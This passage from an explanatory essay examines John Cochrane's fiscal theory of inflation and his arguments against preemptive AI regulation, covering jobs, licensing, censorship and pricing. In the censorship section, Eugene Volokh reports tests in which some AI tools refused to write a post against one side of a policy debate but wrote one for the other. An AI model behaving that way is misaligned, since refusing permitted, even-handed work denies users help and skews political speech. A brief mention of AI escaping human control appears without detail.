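Cochrane thinks people treated this debt differently from the debt of 2008 because they decided the government wouldn't repay all of it. In 2008, he says, the government at least promised to repay. In 2020 and 2021 Congress suspended its rule that new spending needs matching cuts or taxes, and prominent economists were arguing that low interest rates had made debt cheap. Then the Biden administration passed another $2 trillion stimulus when the emergency was ending and budgets would normally have tightened, and Cochrane thinks this is when people stopped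 expecting full repayment.

In the booklet he checks whether the sizes are plausible, using the five years from early 2020 to early 2025:

| | Early 2020 | Early 2025 | Total rise | Rise he assumes people expected | Unexpected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price index | 259.3 | 319.8 | 23% | 2% a year | 13% |
| Federal debt held by the public | $17.2 trillion | $28.9 trillion | 68% | $1 trillion a year | 39% |

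If people had expected the government to repay none of the extra debt, prices should have risen by an unexpected 39%. They rose by 13%, so Cochrane infers that people expected it to repay about two thirds. That estimate is reasonable, but it doesn't test the theory, because any unexpected inflation between zero and 39% would have implied some expected share of repayment, and he has no separate measure of that share.

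His account of the timing is also shaky. In the booklet, he says inflation eased in mid-2022 because of signs that the Democrats were about to lose control of the Senate. They kept the Senate that November but lost the House. His earlier explanation, that people saw there would be no more multi-trillion-dollar spending bills, is easier to defend.

Cochrane (2025) also cites Robert Barro and Francesco Bianchi, who found that countries that spent more had more inflation. This is better evidence, because economists can measure spending. But Keynesians would expect the same pattern, since in their models a big deficit can overheat the economy even if everyone expects the government to repay.

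### The critics

Some economists reject the equation itself. Willem Buiter argued in the *Economic Journal* in 2002 that it is simply the government's budget constraint. In his view, a government, like a household, can't plan to spend more than it will ever earn and count on prices to make up the difference. It has to plan to repay its debts at any price level, so the equation can't determine the price level.

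Cochrane replies that nobody calls the formula for a share price a budget constraint. If a company's shares double in a bubble, the company doesn't have to double its dividends. Likewise, if the price level halves, a government that borrows in its own currency doesn't have to double the real taxes it collects to give its bondholders a windfall. In the early 1930s American consumer prices fell by nearly 30%. The Roosevelt administration left the gold standard and canceled the promise to pay in gold, rather than raise taxes to repay its debts in dollars that were now worth more.

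Cochrane is right about this as long as a government borrows in its own currency. Greece borrows in euros, which it can't print. In Project Syndicate's *Say More* (2023), Cochrane agreed that such a country has to repay, default or find someone to bail it out.

Cochrane has a much harder time showing that the theory is true of any particular country. Nobody can observe expected surpluses, and the equation also holds in new-Keynesian models, where taxes adjust to whatever inflation the central bank chooses. Cochrane proves that any history of interest rates, output and surpluses that fits one theory also fits the other. He advises researchers against building a separate measure of what the debt should be worth, because finance professors tried that with stocks in the 1960s and failed. He recommends that they study historical episodes and ask which story is more plausible.

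The economist Arnold Kling asked the AI model Claude to write a referee's report on the booklet, and published part of it in *John Cochrane gets AI-pilled*. The report contains a good objection to this approach. If Cochrane could tell an equally plausible story with different dates, the theory is too flexible. If he couldn't, he should check his dates against market prices, such as the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected bonds, which reflects the inflation that investors expect.

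Cochrane should find that hard to dismiss, because in finance he insists that a theory of discount rates has to use data other than prices. He concedes in the booklet that long-term interest rates stayed low until the Fed began to raise short-term rates in 2022. If bondholders had realized in early 2021 that they wouldn't get all their money back, they were slow to demand a higher return. He answers, as he did in the 2011 essay, that bond investors also failed to foresee the inflation of the 1970s.

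Other economists explain the inflation of 2021–22 without assuming that people lost faith in the government's budget. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Fed, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2023 that most of the early surge came from higher energy and food prices and from shortages of goods such as cars. The tight labor market added little at first and more later.

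Cochrane objects that a shortage of one thing makes it expensive relative to other things. If people want exercise bikes instead of restaurant dinners, bikes should cost more and dinners less. For both to cost more, people need more money to spend, and he thinks the government gave it to them. He compares the shortages to a carrot that got the horse to pull the cart. He also complains that a "supply shock" is often just the inflation a model fails to explain. That is fair of some models, but Bernanke and Blanchard used data on energy prices, food prices and shortages.

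The two accounts are partly compatible. Shortages can explain which prices rose first, and generous government budgets can explain why customers were able to pay. Both also explain how inflation fell without a recession, because the shortages ended at about the same time as the big spending bills. Prices might have returned to their old level after a temporary shortage. They never did, but the Fed wasn't trying to bring them back, since it aims for 2% inflation from whatever level prices have reached.

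## From the economics of regulation to arguments about AI

Cochrane's writing on regulation starts from the textbook principle that a government should interfere with a market only to fix a market failure. A market failure is a specific reason, such as pollution or monopoly, why free exchange gives a worse result than could be achieved. On this view, anyone who proposes a regulation should identify the failure, show that the regulation would fix it, and consider what the regulators might get wrong.

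In "Challenges for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation" (2014), Cochrane argued that the costs and benefits of a financial rule are very hard to quantify in advance, because banks and investors change their behavior in response to it. In "Law and the Regulatory State" (2017), he was more worried about political freedom. He argued that officials with wide discretion over permits and penalties can ruin a company, so its managers can't risk opposing whoever is in power.

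Cochrane thinks regulators often come to serve the firms or groups they should be restraining, a problem known as regulatory capture. He still favors some rules. In a June 2026 *Washington Post* op-ed, he urged Kevin Warsh, the new chairman of the Federal Reserve, to concentrate on banks' short-term debt, which can set off a run. But economists have very little experience with AI, compared with the centuries of bank runs they can learn from.

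### A Grumpy Economist bot

In *I'm Ready to Be Automated*, a 2024 Chicago Booth essay adapted from his blog, Cochrane considers what AI might do to his own job. He estimates that he has about a thousand stories, nearly all picked up from other people, and says that a question works like a prompt for one of them. He therefore thinks a bot trained on his blog, columns and papers would give "a darn good approximation" of his answers.

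Cochrane expects AI to have trouble with the original thinking his work occasionally requires, though he admits he may be deluding himself about how original he is. For example, the Stanford economist Robert Hall once asked him why government bonds earn so little if they are a claim on budget surpluses, which shrink in recessions just as dividends do. Cochrane took a few weeks to find an answer, which became a chapter of his 2023 book.

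He doesn't conclude that AI will put columnists out of work. If AI makes columns cheaper to produce, readers will want more of them. If the price falls by half, total spending on columns rises only if readers buy more than twice as many. Total spending on books did rise after the invention of movable type. Cochrane is less sure that the same will happen with commentary, because columns also take time to read, and AI doesn't reduce that time. He had about 50 unread articles open in his browser.

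### "Just Relax"

That September he contributed to *The Digitalist Papers*, a volume on AI and democracy modeled on the Federalist Papers, the essays that made the case for the US Constitution. The editors wrote in Fortune (2024) that they had asked 19 authors for their thoughts. Cochrane was a natural choice, since one of the editors was Condoleezza Rice, the director of the Hoover Institution. According to Hoover's account of the launch, Rice said there that she preferred light regulation while the technology was young. Two years later, Cochrane publicly disagreed with another of the editors, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

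In his essay "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", Cochrane argued against preemptive regulation, in which a government imposes rules on a technology before anyone has observed its harms. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, highlighted his claim that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy". He also thought that people who ask only about AI's dangers lose their sense of proportion, because a major war or a deadly pandemic would be far worse than anything they can describe. The essay ends with "Relax. It's going to be great", in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*. The law professor Eugene Volokh, a Hoover colleague, recommended the essay there but said he was "somewhat more worried".

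### "We Must Act Now"

Cochrane's opinion of AI tools rose sharply in February 2026, when he gave a draft of his inflation booklet to Refine, an AI service that critiques academic papers. In a post that Kling quotes at length, he called the results "stunning" and ranked the comments among the best he had received in his career. He also asked Claude to write a program that would download data and draw graphs. The job took five minutes instead of an hour, though the program used many commands he didn't recognize. He told readers who weren't using such tools to start now. In July, however, he told the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that he was still "a light user" because he was waiting to see which model turned out best. As of April 2026, his list of recent papers included none about AI.

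The Cato interview was about a statement that Brynjolfsson and three other organizers had released on July 13. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, and two days later the number of signatures was approaching 2,000, according to Axios (2026). The signers wrote that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "act now" to understand the economics of AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer it toward complementing humans.

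Cochrane wrote on X, "You must be kidding." He was glad that no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and he said that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. On the Cato podcast he added that huge numbers of economists were already studying AI, and that the call for more research sounded like a request for subsidies. He joked that AI had so far raised productivity mainly in writing "blathering papers" about AI.

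### Foresight

In "Just Relax" (much of it reproduced in Sooran's *Cochrane's Law*), Cochrane lists inventions from movable type to Twitter and says that nobody foresaw their social and political consequences. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who later signed the statement, agrees that disruption has unforeseen consequences. He concludes that society must pay more attention to the next wave of innovation and not leave its institutions in the hands of tech entrepreneurs. Cochrane concludes instead that if nobody can foresee the consequences, the government can't do anything about them.

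That doesn't follow, because people buy fire insurance without knowing whether their house will burn down, and a government can strengthen unemployment insurance without knowing which jobs will disappear. Cochrane also makes his own forecasts when he writes that AI will follow the same path as airplanes and that it's going to be great.

His objection to steering is stronger, because steering requires someone to know in advance what each kind of AI will do to workers. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who is not a libertarian, has the same doubt. On Noahpinion, Smith points out that businesspeople and inventors couldn't predict how the last round of AI would affect the labor market, so they are unlikely to be able to choose the effects of the next one.

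### Market failure and capture

Cochrane asked on the podcast, "Where's the market failure?", because the signers hadn't named one. Acemoglu's complaint, quoted by Axios, is that AI companies are pursuing "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". That isn't a market failure in Cochrane's sense, because customers gain when a machine does a job more cheaply. Acemoglu has a better argument in his academic work, where he finds that American tax law favors machines over workers, so firms may automate a job even when the machine saves society nothing. But Congress could correct that in the tax code without directing how AI develops.

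The case for regulation is easier to make when AI harms outsiders. If criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the cost and the model's developer may pay nothing. Economists have treated pollution as this kind of problem for a century. Such harm is a market failure by Cochrane's own standard, but it doesn't by itself justify licensing, since courts could make developers pay for the damage instead.

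Licensing worries Cochrane most. His interviewer, Ryan Bourne, said that at least two signers wanted developers to prove to a regulator that a model was safe before releasing it, as drug companies must. Cochrane thinks such a rule would protect the largest AI companies. He said a firm that has put $100 billion into a model owns something with a half-life of about six months and no profits, so it badly wants to keep newcomers from building on its ideas. "Just Relax" draws on George Stigler and other economists who found that telephone companies, airlines and railroads used regulation to keep out competitors.

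The signers did include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic. But a wish to protect AI companies doesn't explain why Acemoglu or Paul Krugman signed, and the signers didn't call for licenses in the statement. Cochrane's argument about capture is a good reason to design any licensing system carefully, and perhaps not to have one, but it is a weak reason to dismiss everything else a government might do.

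### Censorship

Cochrane regards chatbots as a means of communication because they spread knowledge between people, and he says governments censor communication when they can. He told Bourne that a regulator checking a new chatbot would begin by asking it who really won the 2020 election. Chinese regulators already make sure that chatbots avoid discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre.

His American example in "Just Relax" is *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit over federal officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts about Covid and other subjects. He writes that the officials used threats of regulation to censor Facebook and X. The Supreme Court did not decide whether they had, because it ruled in June 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

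Private companies can restrict speech too. Cochrane complained that the models give "the party line" on vaccines, but the companies trained them to do that when no American regulator was approving chatbots. At the launch of *The Digitalist Papers*, on a panel recorded by the Hoover Institution, Volokh described tests in which some AI tools refused to write a post against letting transgender athletes compete in women's sports but would write one in favor. He feared that two or three companies might come to influence elections this way.

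Cochrane's remedy is competition, which Volokh finds less convincing than he once did. Conservatives who disliked the moderation on big social networks started their own, Parler, and in January 2021 Google and Apple removed it from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. This objection also partly supports Cochrane's case, because a licensing system that only large companies could satisfy would leave users with even fewer chatbots to choose from. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the same panel, favored AI models that anyone can download and modify, but blamed open image generators for an explosion of child pornography, which he called the clearest harm since ChatGPT appeared.

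### Jobs

Bourne said the signers' main concern was job losses. Cochrane replied that people have feared this from every new technology, and that the workers always found other things to do. He said 70% of Americans worked on farms in 1900, before the tractor. The real figure was about 40%, but he is right that the farmers' descendants found other work.

Cochrane explained that most jobs are bundles of tasks, so a worker who no longer has to answer email can do more of the rest. Each worker then produces more, so the product gets cheaper and customers buy more of it. In the British textile industry of the early 1800s, automated looms lowered skilled weavers' wages, but total employment in the industry rose dramatically. Cheaper legal and personnel work may also let people start companies that would be too small to survive today.

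Korinek thinks the comparison fails because of the difference in speed. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the press release for the statement, he says that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. This is the best reply to Cochrane's history, because over decades a weaver's children could go into another trade even if the weaver couldn't. Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. In the United States that would be around 16 million jobs, or about 130,000 a month. Cochrane recalled, without being sure of the number, that 2.5 million Americans lose a job every month. On those figures the extra losses look manageable, but many people who lose a job today can find a similar one elsewhere, which is harder when the whole occupation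 is shrinking.

The most worrying evidence so far concerns workers aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues had found that employment in this age group fell in the occupations most exposed to AI. Cochrane called the evidence that young people were struggling "anecdotal" and suggested that many graduates had prepared badly for work. Calling it anecdotal was unfair, because it comes from payroll records. In August the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported, with more data, that the gap for young workers had widened to 19%. The same update found no widespread displacement, which agrees with Cochrane's view of the labor market as a whole. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 economists, summarized in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains.

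Cochrane concedes that some people's wages will fall, and says that in the long run we should worry about wages, not the number of jobs. India has far more jobs than the United States because it has far more people, but its workers earn much less. Some critics fear that if AI could do nearly all work at a low enough cost, people might still find jobs but earn too little to live on. Cochrane's examples don't rule that out, because each earlier machine left plenty of work that only people could do.

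He was especially scornful of an executive order on AI and jobs by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and said that worker-owned collectives and subsidized employment were answers from the 1930s. According to Truth on the Market's *The AI Jobs Panic Comes to Sacramento*, much of the order consists of studies and reviews, but it also starts the process of changing the state's layoff-notice law. Cochrane argued that rules against firing discourage hiring, as he says they have in Europe, and that people who lose a job to AI will need employers willing to take a chance on them.

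### Harms that cannot be undone

Cochrane would rather correct harms as they appear than regulate preemptively. Airplanes were dangerous at first, and engineers and regulators made them safer by studying what went wrong. He doubts that a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for a Boeing 737 without killing air travel. Delaying a technology can also do harm. He blames vague fears for Europe's near-ban on genetically modified food and for the decline of nuclear power, which made climate change worse. In the 1400s, China's emperors gave up a fleet far better than any in Europe because they feared social change.

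People had time to learn from early aviation, since the first federal law on licensing pilots and aircraft came 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Even the worst crash left nearly all of humanity alive to study it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot protect humanity from a disaster that it doesn't survive. People who fear that advanced AI might escape human control have this kind of disaster in mind.

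Cochrane didn't discuss loss of control in the Cato interview. When Bourne brought up cyberattacks, fraud and military misuse, Cochrane said that the "unknown unknowns" were a bigger risk, then talked about airplanes. But in "Just Relax", he had written that a human-engineered virus had almost certainly caused the Covid pandemic, and that research to make viruses more dangerous was what needed regulating. Scientists still dispute the origin of Covid. If Cochrane is right, though, waiting for the harm to appear led to millions of deaths. He would need to explain why AI is more like airplanes than like those viruses.

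### Interest rates in an AI boom

Before Warsh became chairman of the Federal Reserve, he suggested that AI would raise productivity enough to put downward pressure on prices, which would let the Fed cut interest rates. Cochrane thinks an AI boom would more likely raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation).

One reason to expect an AI boom to raise interest rates is that companies need a great deal of money to build data centers and train models. They must offer a higher return to persuade people to save more and spend less, and they can afford to because new equipment earns more in a boom. The other reason follows from the equation at the start of Cochrane's textbook. People who expect to be much richer next year value an extra dollar next year less than an extra dollar today. If this lowers the price of a safe promise of $100 in a year from $95 to $93, the interest rate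 on it rises from 5.3% to 7.5%. In practice, interest rates follow expected growth much less closely than the simple theory implies, but Cochrane is probably right that they rise when expected growth does.

He also sees no need for the Fed to fight the falling prices. Suppose workers produce 5% more per hour. Wages can rise 5% while prices stay the same, or prices can fall by about 5% while wages stay the same. In both cases a week's pay buys 5% more. In the 1930s prices fell because customers had stopped buying, which is a different problem.

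Cochrane warned Congress not to count on the AI boom to pay its debts. Faster growth produces more tax revenue only if it turns into taxable income, and Congress can easily spend whatever comes in. His own equation for government debt also gives reason for caution, because although AI could increase future surpluses, a higher discount rate would make each dollar of them worth less today.

### Personalized prices

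In *Should AI Decide What You Pay?*, a short broadcast published by Hoover's Freedom Frequency in November 2026, Cochrane discussed companies' use of AI and personal data to estimate what each customer would pay. Some politicians had already passed laws against the practice, but Cochrane defended it, using an ice cream shop as an example.

One customer will pay up to $7.53 for a sundae, another $5.22 and a third $2.73, and each sundae costs the shop $2.72 to make. If those are the only customers and the shop must set one price, it makes the most money by charging $5.22. It sells two sundaes and earns $5.00 above their cost, but the third customer doesn't buy one, even though he would pay more than his sundae costs to make. If the shop can charge each customer the most they will pay, it sells three and earns $7.32 above their cost. A shop that owes $6 in rent can stay open only with the personalized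 prices.

The customers in this example get no bargain, because the shop charges each of them the most they would pay. Cochrane replies that profits go back to people who own shares, and that governments shouldn't redistribute income by interfering with prices. He also admits that once a company has covered its fixed costs, such as rent and research, further personalized pricing only adds to its profits. Companies already charge people different prices through coupons, loyalty programs and complicated fares. These waste customers' time, and AI could vary prices at almost no cost.

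He acknowledged "a theoretical argument for regulation" here but doubted that regulators were competent to handle the problem. He also thought companies would restrain themselves, because everybody hates paying more than other customers. That seems optimistic, since a customer can tell when a car dealer is haggling but may never find out that an app has charged someone else less.
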